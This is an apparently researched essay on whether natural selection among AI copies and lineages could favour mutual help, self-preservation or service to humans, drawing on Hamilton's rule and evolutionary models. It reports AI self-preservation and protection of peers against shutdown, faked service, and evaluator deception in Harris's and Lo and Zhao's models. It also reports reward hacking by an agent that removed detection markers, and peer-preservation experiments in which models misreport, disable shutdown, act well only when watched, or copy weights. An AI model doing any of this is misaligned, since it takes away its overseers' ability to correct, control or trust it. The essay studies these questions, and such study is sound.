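*Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) describes a test in fig wasps of whether closer relatives fight less. The males of many species have no wings and mate only with females in the fig where they developed. In some species they have armoured bodies and huge mandibles, and they tear off one another's limbs and heads. Males in a fig are closer relatives when few mothers lay eggs there, but this need not reduce fighting, because any mating that one male leaves to a brother comes, on average, at the expense of another equally close relative. West and colleagues report that, across species, neither the average level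 of injury nor the proportion of badly injured males was related to estimated relatedness.

Female fig wasps fly away and compete with strangers for new figs, so an extra daughter competes little with her sisters, while an extra son competes mostly with his brothers for mates. Theory therefore predicts that mothers will produce more daughters than sons. With two mothers per fig, the predicted proportion of sons is 25%, and it approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. West and colleagues cite extensive evidence for this pattern in insects, mites and other organisms.

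AI copies that share a developer's computers may be more like the male wasps. In another paper, Taylor (1992) notes that Hamilton had considered populations divided into batches, each with a "standard-sized pool of reproductive potential", and had expected altruism to spread more slowly in them. A fixed compute budget is very nearly such a pool. If a developer has 1,000 slots and runs one model in all of them, there will be 1,000 copies however much they help one another, and any slot that a helper gives up will go to another copy.

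Now suppose that the model has 900 of the 1,000 slots, and that the developer reassigns slots without regard to lineage. On average, the lineage gets back 0.9 of the slot the helper gave up, and its other members lose 2.7 of the three slots that go to the recipient. The lineage's net gain is 0.2 of a slot, compared with 1 if it had half the slots. A lineage therefore gains less from each act of help as its share of the developer's slots grows, even though it has more relatives to help.

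We can include this competition in Hamilton's rule by changing how we measure relatedness. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), the rule still gives the right answer if we compare the recipient with the helper's local competitors rather than the whole population. A copy that both helps and competes with identical copies is no more closely related to those it helps than to its competitors, so *r* is zero by this measure.

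Competition among copies need not cancel the benefits of helping. If copies that work well together bring in more customers, the developer may buy more computers, and new copies then need not displace old ones, though the developer might use the new computers for a different model. In Taylor's model, helping among the young just before they disperse can spread even when the helper recovers only a fraction of the fitness it gives up, because much of the resulting competition happens elsewhere. Copies that helped one another prepare for work with different customers would be similar if they then displaced rival models.

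Gardner and West point out in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* that relatives can also disperse as a group, which reduces local competition without reducing kinship. A customer who replaced a rival's whole team with a team of copies would create the same conditions for AI. To judge whether help among copies would spread, we therefore need to know how the developer assigns computers and what each new copy replaces.

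### Robots that share and parents that feed their young

Evolution in simulated populations can favour helping without anyone rewarding it directly. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that searched for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep *c* points or give them up, in which case the other seven robots shared *b* points. In each robot, 33 artificial genes with random starting values set the strengths of the 33 connections in its neural network. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes, which the program then mixed and mutated.

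The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with clones. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one unrelated robot gave about 0.75, and eight robots drawn at random gave 0. They tested all 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots evolved for 500 generations.

In every combination where *r* was greater than *c/b*, robots evolved to share most of their food, and where it was smaller they evolved to share little. When the two were equal, the average proportion of food shared stayed at its starting level of about half, but individual populations drifted far apart, as we would expect if selection neither favoured nor opposed sharing. Hamilton's rule held even though its usual derivations assume that mutations have small effects, and more than 40% of the mutations Waibel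 and colleagues tested changed a robot's performance by over a quarter.

The design did help the rule hold in other ways. The value of a shared item didn't depend on whether the recipients shared too, so costs and benefits could be added together. Points could stand in for copies because the program made a robot's chance of reproducing proportional to its points. Robots from all 200 groups competed for places in the next generation, so the groupmates a robot helped didn't mainly take places from other groupmates.

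*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a simpler test with the same outcome. In 10 runs of 500 generations each, robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often. In another 10 runs, robots paired with unrelated partners ended up helping less often than they would have by accident.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) used no score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They placed 2,000 agents with random neural-network weights on a grid of 10,000 squares where plants grew. Agents used energy to act and regained it by eating plants. An agent with enough energy could give one plant's worth of it to a neighbour. It could also produce one offspring, which received its parent's weights with small random changes. The agents learned nothing during their lives, so a habit of feeding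 others could arise only through evolution.

The researchers made life harder for infants in three ways, one of which was to reduce the energy they got from each plant, and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 time steps for each setting. When being fed lengthened infants' lives more, agents fed others more often and directed more of the food to their own offspring. Differences in this benefit explained only about 25% of the variation in how much feeding took place and 12% of the variation in how selective it was (both measured on a logarithmic scale).

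Taylor-Davies and colleagues then removed the agents' ability to recognise their own offspring, which weakened the pattern. Placing newborns at random on the grid, instead of next to their parents, weakened it more. If AI copies behave like these agents, how developers group them could matter more than whether they can recognise one another.

However, feeding one's own young is a rather weak form of altruism. Hamilton measured reproduction by counting adult offspring, so a parent that keeps its infants alive adds to its own reproduction. The robots that shared food with groupmates are better evidence for Hamilton's explanation of sterile workers.

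These simulated populations differ from deployed AI models in ways that affect the result. Random mutation kept producing robots that shared slightly more or less, whereas developers usually change a model's weights by training it towards behaviour they want. Small differences between the robots could also add up over 500 generations, and no commercial model has had nearly that many releases. Most importantly, sharing food directly increased the recipients' chances of reproducing, but when one deployed copy helps another, the number of copies changes only if people respond by deploying more or fewer.

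Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could provide a test closer to today's models if its agents could also give each other money.

### Does Hamilton's rule always hold?

Biologists have disagreed about how general the rule is. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that it "almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists signed a reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011), which called inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

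The two sides were partly talking about different rules. *Hamilton's rule and its discontents* distinguishes a special version, which needs restrictive assumptions, from a general version, which doesn't. The derivation from fixed costs and benefits that add up gives a special version. To use the general version, a biologist records how many offspring each individual had, whether it had the trait and whether its partner did. The biologist then fits a straight-line formula to the data and calls its slopes *b* and −*c*. This fitting always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the trait, so they drop out of the Price equation just as chance did. The resulting rule therefore gives the correct direction of selection, whatever the true effects of helping.

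The objection is that a rule may not predict anything if it can't fail. Allen points out that we must know how the trait's frequency changed before we can fit the slopes. If helping has more complicated effects, we also can't learn much from the fitted slopes about why the trait spread or what will happen under other conditions.

Lineage A's private shorthand illustrates this. The writer loses one copy by using it, and a reader from A gains three. Suppose again that the company pairs systems at random, so relatedness is zero. If A has 10% of the slots, fitting a straight-line formula gives a cost of 0.7 and a benefit of 0.3. If A has half the slots, the fit gives a cost of −0.5, as if writing notes were good for the writer, and a benefit of 1.5. The fitted rule correctly implies that the shorthand declines at 10% and spreads at 50%. But someone who measured the cost as 0.7 when A had 10%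 of the slots would wrongly expect the shorthand to decline at 50% too.

The simple rule still fails with the numbers from the set-up, *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. With *r* = 0, it predicts that the shorthand will always decline, but the shorthand spreads once A has more than a third of the slots.

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) proposes replacing the single rule with a family of rules that have extra terms for nonlinear or joint effects. For the shorthand, we add a benefit that arises only when both partners have the trait, as in Queller's expanded rule. With random pairing, we multiply this benefit by A's share of the slots, so the shorthand spreads when 3 times that share exceeds 1. The cost stays at 1 and the joint benefit at 3 however many slots A has.

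All the rules in van Veelen's family give the right direction when we fit them to data. So does a rule that ignores partners and fits only the total effect of having the trait. Biologists don't use that rule for social behaviour because it hides the effects of helping, and van Veelen argues that the standard rule has the same fault when it leaves out a joint effect. He generated data in which reproduction depended only on the square of a trait's value. A straight-line fit estimated the linear effect at 0.984, although its true value was 0. A formula that included the square estimated the linear effect at 0.040 and the squared effect at 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

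Van Veelen therefore thinks that asking whether Hamilton's rule holds is a waste of time, and that researchers should ask which version fits a given behaviour. A good sign that a version fits is that its estimated costs and benefits stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. One reviewer of his paper welcomed it as a possible step towards reconciliation, but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra terms, since they rarely estimate all the terms in the original rule. Van Veelen accepted that studies which only compare more and less related groups might be little affected, but called that approach perhaps "a bit unambitious".

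In the most recent dispute over inclusive fitness, Fromhage and colleagues claim that the concept can't explain termite queens. A queen can't reproduce without workers, so subtracting all the offspring she owes to others' help leaves her with none. They propose a replacement called folk inclusive fitness, which keeps those offspring in the queen's total. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's method removes only help that differs from the population average. They calculate that a queen with *N* workers has about *N* times the inclusive fitness of a single worker. They also say that folk inclusive fitness counts offspring twice, and that its seemingly correct predictions result from two errors cancelling out.

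Wild and West also keep Hamilton's rule in its original form when partners produce a joint benefit, by dividing that benefit equally between them. Joint benefits are probably common among AI agents too. If one agent writes a program and another tests it, neither agent's work may be worth much without the other's. Wild and West's analysis assumes weak selection, meaning that the trait makes only a small difference to reproduction. This assumption is reasonable for much of animal evolution, which mostly proceeds by small steps, but it is less safe for AI, because a company can replace one model with another across all its servers in a day.

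Predicting that selection will favour mutual help among AI copies requires estimates of *b* and *c* that don't depend on already knowing which systems spread. The version of Hamilton's rule that biologists fit afterwards can't provide them, but Van Veelen's approach can if it starts from a model of how help affects later copying, including joint benefits and copies that lose their places. A developer could estimate these effects by randomly switching help on and off among agents doing the same jobs and counting later deployments. It could then repeat the experiment with the lineage holding 10%, 50% and 90% of the slots. If the estimates of *b* and *c* stayed the same, the simple rule would be adequate. If they changed, the model would need another term before anyone used it to predict what a larger lineage would do.

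## Modelling selection between whole AI lineages

Hamilton's rule compares individuals that help with individuals that don't. A trait could also spread because lineages that have it outlast lineages that lack it, whether or not any copy helps another. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this kind of competition. In Harris's model, from April, AI programs design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each program gets. In Lo and Zhao's model, from November, all the instances of a lineage can fail at once, and their recovery depends partly on people. Either model could support the claim that selection favours lineage-preserving traits, but only if the spread of those traits follows from the model's assumptions and isn't itself assumed.

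### A family tree of self-designed programs

Genetic mutations are random, and a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. Harris expects change to be much more directed when AI systems design their successors, and so replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program is a point on the tree and designs programs further along it, with a fixed probability for each design. Branches never rejoin or lead back to an earlier point. A program's fitness is the number of successors it produces per generation. Humans control this number by allocating computing power, so they select among programs as breeders do.

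A program's fitness alone poorly predicts whether its descendants will fill the population. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2, while program Y has a fitness of 1.1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, X has far more descendants than Y. By the sixth generation, Y's descendants outnumber X's by about 8.4 to 7.5, and by the twentieth they make up 96% of the two families combined.

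Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent, the per-generation growth factor of all a program's descendants together. If *Z*(*s*) is the number of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. It is 1.2 for X and 1.5 for Y. The fitness of X and Y themselves does not affect the exponent, because it is only one factor in an ever longer product. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 2, the exponent is the geometric mean, about 1.41, because growth factors multiply across generations. When *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) does not converge, the exponent does not exist, and Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.

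A program's descendants include all the descendants of its successors, so no successor can have a higher exponent than the program that designed it. As a result, if every program has an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the founder's will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, a process Harris calls winnowing.

One of Harris's examples shows how a single worse successor can set a line back permanently. The founder has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a better successor or a worse one. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The founder's exponent is 2, twice its own fitness, because the fitness of a line that improves at every step approaches 2. A program whose line goes up once and then down has a fitness of 1.25, higher than the founder's, but its exponent is only 1.5, so its line's share of the population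 will shrink towards zero.

Selection between lineages can also favour one that changes easily over one that keeps its design intact. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily. The repeat worked like a switch, letting the bacteria adapt again and again, and selection favoured that lineage over the others.

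The lineage exponent differs from inclusive fitness. Hamilton thought of inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism, although *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that other biologists apply the term to traits, strategies or lineages. The exponent counts every descendant in full and leaves out sisters and cousins. If a program helped a sister program to multiply, its own exponent would not rise. We therefore cannot infer from a high exponent how a program treats its relatives.

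### Locked copies

In the basic model, programs can design successors less fit than themselves, so average fitness can fall. Harris considers two conditions that limit this decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. Long-run growth per generation then can't fall below η times the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach. This guarantee may be weak. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 5, the floor is 0.5, and a population at that floor would halve every generation.

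The stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has a finite limit, the population's average fitness approaches that limit and the locked copies' share approaches 100%.

Suppose η is 1% and the limit is 2. Unlocked programs lose at least 1% of their offspring to the locked group, so their numbers can't grow by a factor of more than 1.98 per generation. A locked line has no such loss, so if its fitness is 1.99, it will eventually outgrow all the unlocked programs put together, though a tenfold gain on them may take about 460 generations.

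Harris assumed the locking, so this result does not prove that evolution favours self-preservation. Every program in the model produces locked copies, so none has to compete with programs that don't. Locked programs also never produce unlocked ones. Harris treats locking as something people might want to build in to keep good designs from being lost, provided they can measure how useful a program really is.

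Whether locking would evolve by itself depends on what a program would otherwise do with the offspring it locks. Exact copying is a good use of resources if the program is already close to the best possible design and most of its redesigns make things worse. But if the next design is usually better, a program that locks a tenth of its offspring leaves that tenth with an obsolete design.

Even when locked copies take over, no particular design has to last. Harris gives the example of a sequence of programs with fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each of which produces some locked copies and passes the rest of its resources to a slightly better successor. The locked copies take over as a group, but each locked line eventually loses to a later one with higher fitness, so the share held by any single design shrinks towards zero. An agent that wanted its own exact weights to survive could not count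 on that under this model.

The takeover result fails if fitness can rise without limit. Locked copies are then guaranteed only a share η of the population. In another of Harris's constructions, each program in a main line is far fitter than the one before. For example, 10% of each program's offspring might be locked copies, 1% a better successor and 89% failures with zero fitness. If fitness rises fast enough along the line, the failures make up almost 89% of the population in generation after generation, and nearly all the locked copies come from the newest program. Average fitness reaches ever higher peaks, but Harris doesn't know whether it can also keep dropping back to low levels.

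Physical limits probably bound the fitness of real AI systems, but the unbounded case may be the better guide while designs are still improving quickly.

### Deception as a part of fitness

Harris also considers programs that gain computing power by fooling their evaluators. In this version, a program's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deception. With locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions approach their maximums. If capability can add at most 3 and deception at most 1, only a program that is as capable and as deceptive as possible reaches the maximum fitness of 4.

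Harris suggests that automated tests with no human judgment would remove the selection for deceiving people, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. However, the conclusion depends heavily on adding the contributions of capability and deception together. In the model, deception never backfires or takes resources away from capability, and programs develop the two traits independently. If people caught some deceivers and cut off their computing power, the fittest program might well be honest.

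High average fitness would not guarantee safety even if evaluators measured usefulness well. Harris points out that if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help much that nearly all the others are close to the ideal.

### Why shared failure changes what selection favours

In Harris's model, the number of successors a program has does not depend on luck. Lo and Zhao focus on bad luck that could stop all of a lineage's instances at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown.

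Plants face a similar problem when droughts are unpredictable. If every seed of a lineage germinates in the same dry year, the lineage may end. Leaving some seeds dormant spreads this risk, and is an example of what biologists call bet hedging. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* uses dormancy to illustrate the difference between an individual's success in a given year and its genetic lineage's success over many years.

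*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example with AI agents. In 80% of generations, only copies that pursue their task leave successors, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. All copies in a generation face the same conditions. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage made up of such copies dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule, and has only about a 1% chance of lasting 20 generations. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average.

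Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to service to humans, which they call aligned behaviour. In their model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from three months to a year. Each generation, an instance can put all the resources it earns into making more instances, or it can spend a fraction *c* of them on serving people. With probability *p*, a shock hits the whole lineage. After a shock, the probability that people restore an instance is *s* if it served them and 1 − *s* if it didn't. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself.

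Since growth multiplies over time, the long-run growth rate is an average of logarithms:

growth rate = *p* × log(growth factor in a shock) + (1 − *p*) × log(growth factor in a normal generation)

Suppose that people always identify correctly who served them (*s* = 1) and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share *f* of its instances serve humans, its growth factor is proportional to *f* in a shock and to 1 − *cf* in a normal generation. Raising *f* increases the logarithm of the shock factor and reduces the logarithm of the normal factor. Weighted by the probability of each kind of generation, the gain and the loss balance when *f* = *p/c*. With a shock probability *p* of 0.05 and a cost *c* of 0.10, the favoured share is 0.50.

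The table shows the effect for a lineage in which each self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in a normal generation and each serving instance leaves one after a shock.

| Share of instances serving humans | Growth factor in a shock | Growth factor in a normal generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.5 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.485 | 30% |
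| 50% | 0.5 | 1.425 | 35% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.35 | 33% |

This result depends on instances failing together. If each instance had an independent 5% chance of failing, a self-directed instance would leave 1.425 successors on average and a serving one about 1.33. The lineage would lose about the same small fraction of its instances every generation, with no danger of losing them all, so selection would favour complete self-direction.

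The result also depends on shocks being unpredictable. Plants can do better than bet hedging if they have a reliable cue for when to germinate, such as soil moisture. If AI instances had an equally reliable warning of shocks, selection in the model would favour serving people only when a shock was coming, which is 5% of the time.

### What weakens service to humans

People will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and a lineage may be able to recover without them. Lo and Zhao include both possibilities in a formula for the favoured share when people offer restoration but no rewards in normal times:

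*f* = *p/c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a/r*

Here *r* is 2*s* − 1, and *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by humans' capacity to restore it. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the favoured share is 0 or 1 respectively. The first subtraction accounts for restoration that reaches instances which did nothing to earn it, and the second accounts for the lineage's independence.

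With the same shock probability and cost as before, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.9 reduces the favoured share from 0.50 to about 0.38. If the lineage can also restore itself at a fifth of human capacity, the share falls to about 0.14, and at about a third of human capacity it reaches zero. Without self-restoration, the share reaches zero when people's accuracy falls to about 74%.

Accuracy matters because a general benefit to humanity gives the lineage that provides it no advantage over its rivals. Suppose one lineage's service makes people richer, and they spend more on restoring AI systems of every kind. Rival lineages gain just as much without giving anything up. If *s* is 1/2, people restore serving and self-directed instances equally often, and selection favours providing no service.

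One of the two ways a lineage can become more independent is by investing part of its resources in its own backups. In the example with 90% accuracy, if human restoration is worth one successor per instance, serving people yields 8 units of restoration per unit of resources. Once private backups yield more than that, selection favours investing in backups alone. When the lineage switches, it still puts about 3.8% of its resources into protection, but none of that goes to people any more.

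AIs can also become more independent without new technology, because a fixed amount of human help is spread across more instances as their population grows. If self-restoration already equals a fifth of human capacity, the favoured share drops from 0.14 to zero when the AI population grows to about 1.6 times its size. If the population can keep growing without human help, the service eventually disappears for good.

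People may also stop checking which systems were helpful, because checking takes effort and everybody can enjoy the resulting help, even those who don't check. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, the proportion of humans who check declines.

### A rule that resembles Hamilton's

The picture changes if people also reward service in normal times. Let *B* be the reward, measured as a fraction of what an instance normally earns for its lineage. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours serving humans all the time whenever *s* is above 1/2 and

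*rB* ≥ *c*

At 90% accuracy, *r* is 0.8, so a cost of 0.10 requires a reward of at least 0.125. A smaller reward of 0.05 still raises the favoured share from 0.38 to about 0.72.

Lo and Zhao's rule resembles Hamilton's rule in substance as well as notation. Like relatedness, its *r* is a difference between two chances, here the chance that people reward an instance that served them minus the chance that they reward one that didn't. In both rules, *r* measures how reliably the benefit goes to those with the trait. But in Lo and Zhao's rule, the benefit returns to the instance that served people and no relative is involved, which makes it closer to Queller's kith selection than to kin selection.

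People can also punish systems that don't serve them, by limiting how many copies they may have. Lo and Zhao find that this works only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too harsh. In their example, serving people reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking service by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. People misjudge one instance in ten. Honest service grows fastest if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished instance's successors. With a weaker penalty, instances grow faster by ignoring people. A harsher penalty harms misjudged honest instances so much that faking service becomes the better strategy. In this model, unlike Harris's, deception slows growth and honesty can win.

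### Copies that act as one

The bet-hedging argument assumes that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, which is questionable for AI systems with the same weights. If a lineage serves people half the time, half of its copies might serve in every generation, or all of them might serve in some generations and none in others.

In the second case, the lineage loses the benefit of mixing. If people restore only instances that served them, a shock in a generation when no copies served would destroy the lineage. Lo and Zhao show that perfectly coordinated copies do best by always serving or never serving, except when the two give equal growth.

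Coordination can make copies serve more or less often. At 90% accuracy and without self-restoration, independent copies serve 38% of the time, while coordinated copies do best by always serving. But once the lineage can restore itself at more than about 2.5% of human capacity, coordinated copies do best by never serving, whereas independent copies still serve some of the time until self-restoration reaches about 32%.

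Real deployments probably lie in between. Instances behave differently when given different prompts and tasks, but a change to the weights or to a standard system prompt can alter the behaviour of all of them at once.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has good estimates of the parameters. Lo and Zhao say the shock probability is especially uncertain because there is no record of the kind of failure their model describes. Even the ratio *p/c* depends on how long a generation lasts, since both numbers are measured per cycle. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

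To test how much the parameters matter, they also checked whether the favoured share was high enough for human survival in their model across 400,000 randomly chosen combinations, assuming that AI influence could grow without limit. It was high enough in only 2.4% of cases when people offered restoration but no rewards and lineages couldn't restore themselves. Rewards equal to 20% of normal earnings raised the figure to 36.4%. It rose to 99.7% when they instead assumed more frequent shocks, more accurate people, cheaper service and a lower requirement for survival. These percentages show how sensitive the model is, but they are almost no evidence of how likely humans are to survive.

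The slowness of selection between lineages is another reason for caution. In three simulations, Lo and Zhao started with mostly aligned populations and then removed human control. The median time for selection to bring the population close to the share it favoured ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Even with generations of three months, that is 150 to 550 years. Developers and AI systems will probably redesign their models many times before then.

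### When learning overtakes selection

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection with faster ways for a lineage to change. In their example, the best mix of two actions suddenly shifts from 40% of the first action to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new mix, and the rest have the old one. They count how many generations the population needs to cut its loss of growth by 99%.

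Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare adapted lineage spreads, which takes about 145 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. If learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, the population needs 22 generations. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate new variants of themselves and keep the best. If each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, the population needs 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

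Once lineages can learn, selection between them has little effect, because the poorly adapted lineage catches up and its rival's advantage fades. In the Lamarckian example, the lineage that was well adapted from the start would typically grow from 0.01% of the population to only about 0.015%. The old lineage survives by changing its behaviour, which a locked copy of the kind Harris describes could not do.

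Learning moves a lineage towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator is mistaken, more search only takes the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use. Selection can eventually correct such errors because it depends on actual success. But if the evaluator's target were 55% instead of 60%, the rare lineage with the right behaviour would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

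Selection between lineages is most likely to matter for traits that training and redesign do not change. A tendency to preserve the lineage might be one such trait if nobody tests for it.

### Survival without sacrifice

Harris shows what follows if programs already preserve copies of themselves, but not that selection would make them start. Lo and Zhao do derive a trait that protects the lineage, because lineages that devote some resources to surviving a shared failure outgrow those that devote none. This protection can be private backups or service to humans, whichever is more effective. A lineage's long-run survival is therefore compatible with behaviour that people would welcome, as long as earning their help protects the lineage better than private backups do.

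Neither model includes an act in which one copy gives up successors so that another can have more. Harris leaves out communication and coalitions between programs, and mentions altruism towards kin only as a subject for later work. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance that serves people bears the disadvantage of doing so and has a better chance of being restored, while its self-directed copies gain nothing from its service. Serving instances have fewer successors on average, and the lineage lasts longer because of them. This requires only that they tend to serve people some of the time, not that they care about their relatives.

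The result might be different if people judged a lineage as a whole. A company that repairs a model's weights repairs them for every instance, whatever each one did. If people restored all of a lineage's instances or none, depending on the lineage's total record of service, each instance's service would protect all the others. Selection between lineages would then favour identical copies that made sacrifices for one another. But a variant that stopped serving could still spread within the lineage, like the variant that accepts help and gives none.

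## Testing whether a model has a goal about its lineage

Selection can favour lineages whose members protect one another even if no member cares what happens to its lineage. The last step of the argument, inferring a goal from a helping trait, therefore requires evidence about how individual systems make choices.

### Evolved habits and goals

A reed warbler feeds whatever begs in its nest. Selection has kept this habit because in most nests it feeds the warbler's own young. If a cuckoo has laid an egg in the nest, the warbler feeds the cuckoo chick, even when the chick has grown much larger than the warbler. A bird that aimed to spread its genes would take the chick's size as a reason to stop. More generally, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness.

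Humans are a harder case, because we can understand genetics and plan decades ahead. Yet few people try to have as many surviving descendants as possible. Selection gave our ancestors a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, which were enough to produce plenty of offspring before reliable contraception. Once people could have sex without reproducing, many chose to have few children or none. So even in a species that can have reproduction as a goal, selection mostly produced other goals.

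In ordinary conditions, a habit and a goal lead to the same behaviour. Cuckoos and contraception are informative because in those cases the two lead to different behaviour. We could create a similar case for an AI judge that gives high marks to prose like its own. Suppose developers retrain one of its relatives to write in a different style and tell the judge they have done so. A judge with a lineage goal would still favour the relative, whereas a judge that merely likes familiar prose would not.

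### Grafen's maximising agent

Biologists still find it useful to treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Alan Grafen gave this practice its most thorough defence, in a series of papers he called the formal Darwinism project. He compared the Price equation, which tracks changes in gene frequencies, with an optimisation problem, in which an agent has several possible actions and picks the one that maximises some quantity. For social behaviour, Grafen took that quantity to be inclusive fitness.

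He proved that if every individual takes the best action open to it, we should expect no gene frequency to change, and no available mutant would spread. He also proved the converse, that if selection is changing nothing and no available mutant would spread, every individual is already taking its best action. A third result is that when some individuals do better than others, genes associated with higher inclusive fitness should become more common. These results help to justify biologists who, without knowing which genes are involved, work out an animal's best strategy and then check whether the animal follows it.

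Grafen's defence doesn't show that populations reach the best outcome, since the necessary mutations may never arise or the environment may change first. His results for social behaviour also assume that fitness effects add up, which often isn't true when partners produce something together. And the results concern behaviour, not psychology, since even a plant growing towards the light can behave as if it were solving an optimisation problem.

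Even the claim that an AI model behaves as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness needs evidence. This kind of description works best for traits that selection has refined over many generations in fairly stable conditions, and developers retrain or replace their models too often for those conditions to hold. We therefore can't assume that the description fits a model and use it to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

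### Goals that selection did not produce

A model could have a lineage goal that did not come from selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that scheming models must already be selfish. This is a good objection to using scheming as evidence that natural selection makes AI selfish. But it doesn't show that AI systems have no selfish goals, because training, instructions or the model's own reasoning could also produce them.

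Boudry and Friederich leave one such source, instrumental convergence, outside the scope of their paper. This is the idea that some aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for achieving almost any other aim. They quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's prediction that, unless people build them otherwise, "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation".

An agent with a long project might save a copy of itself just to carry on the work, without having a lineage goal. We could tell the difference by giving relatives and strangers different projects. An agent that cares only about its project would protect another company's model that was working on it, but would have no reason to protect an exact copy of itself assigned to a competing project. An agent with a lineage goal would have reason to protect the copy anyway.

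### Rival explanations for protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight leading models tested sometimes acted to prevent another model's shutdown, though nobody had asked them to. This is the best-known evidence that AI models protect one another. A lineage goal is one possible explanation. The table compares it with five others by what each predicts when the other model, or peer, is a closer relative.

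| Explanation | Effect of making the peer a closer relative | What should matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage goal | More protection | Evidence about the peer's ancestry |
| Imitation of human text | None, unless the scenario presents the peer as family | Friendship, loyalty and unfair treatment |
| General aversion to harm | None | How badly the peer, or a person in its place, would fare |
| Role-play | None, unless kinship seems to be part of the plot | How much the scenario resembles a story |
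| Instrumental reasoning | More protection only if relatives are more useful | The peer's value to the task |
| Developer's stated values | Depends on what the developer's documents cover | Which company trained the protecting model |

Human writing contains many stories in which a loyal character saves a colleague, and a model trained on them may do the same. Safety training also teaches models not to hurt people, and they may extend this to anything that seems able to be harmed. If the model is instead role-playing, it is writing the next scene of what looks like a drama, and might behave differently in ordinary work.

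A Claude model that objected to deleting weights might also be drawing on its developer's policy rather than on an evolved goal. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, points out that Anthropic's constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude that the company will try to preserve the weights of models it has retired. The constitution does not, however, instruct Claude to save copies of itself or other models.

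Several of these explanations could be true at once, and different explanations could be true of different models. We can therefore infer little about the cause from a single rate of protective behaviour. We need to see how the rate varies from peer to peer.

### The peer-preservation experiments

Potter and colleagues gave eight models routine jobs at a fictional company. The model under test, called the critic, had to assess another AI agent's work or manage files that included that agent's weights. If the critic did its job properly, the company would shut down the other agent or delete its weights. Five of the models came from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, came from Chinese start-ups.

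A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, describes six scenarios and four kinds of misconduct. A critic could misreport the peer's performance, disable the shutdown process, behave honestly only when it believed people were watching, or copy the peer's weights to another server. The researchers also recorded when critics openly refused to do the job.

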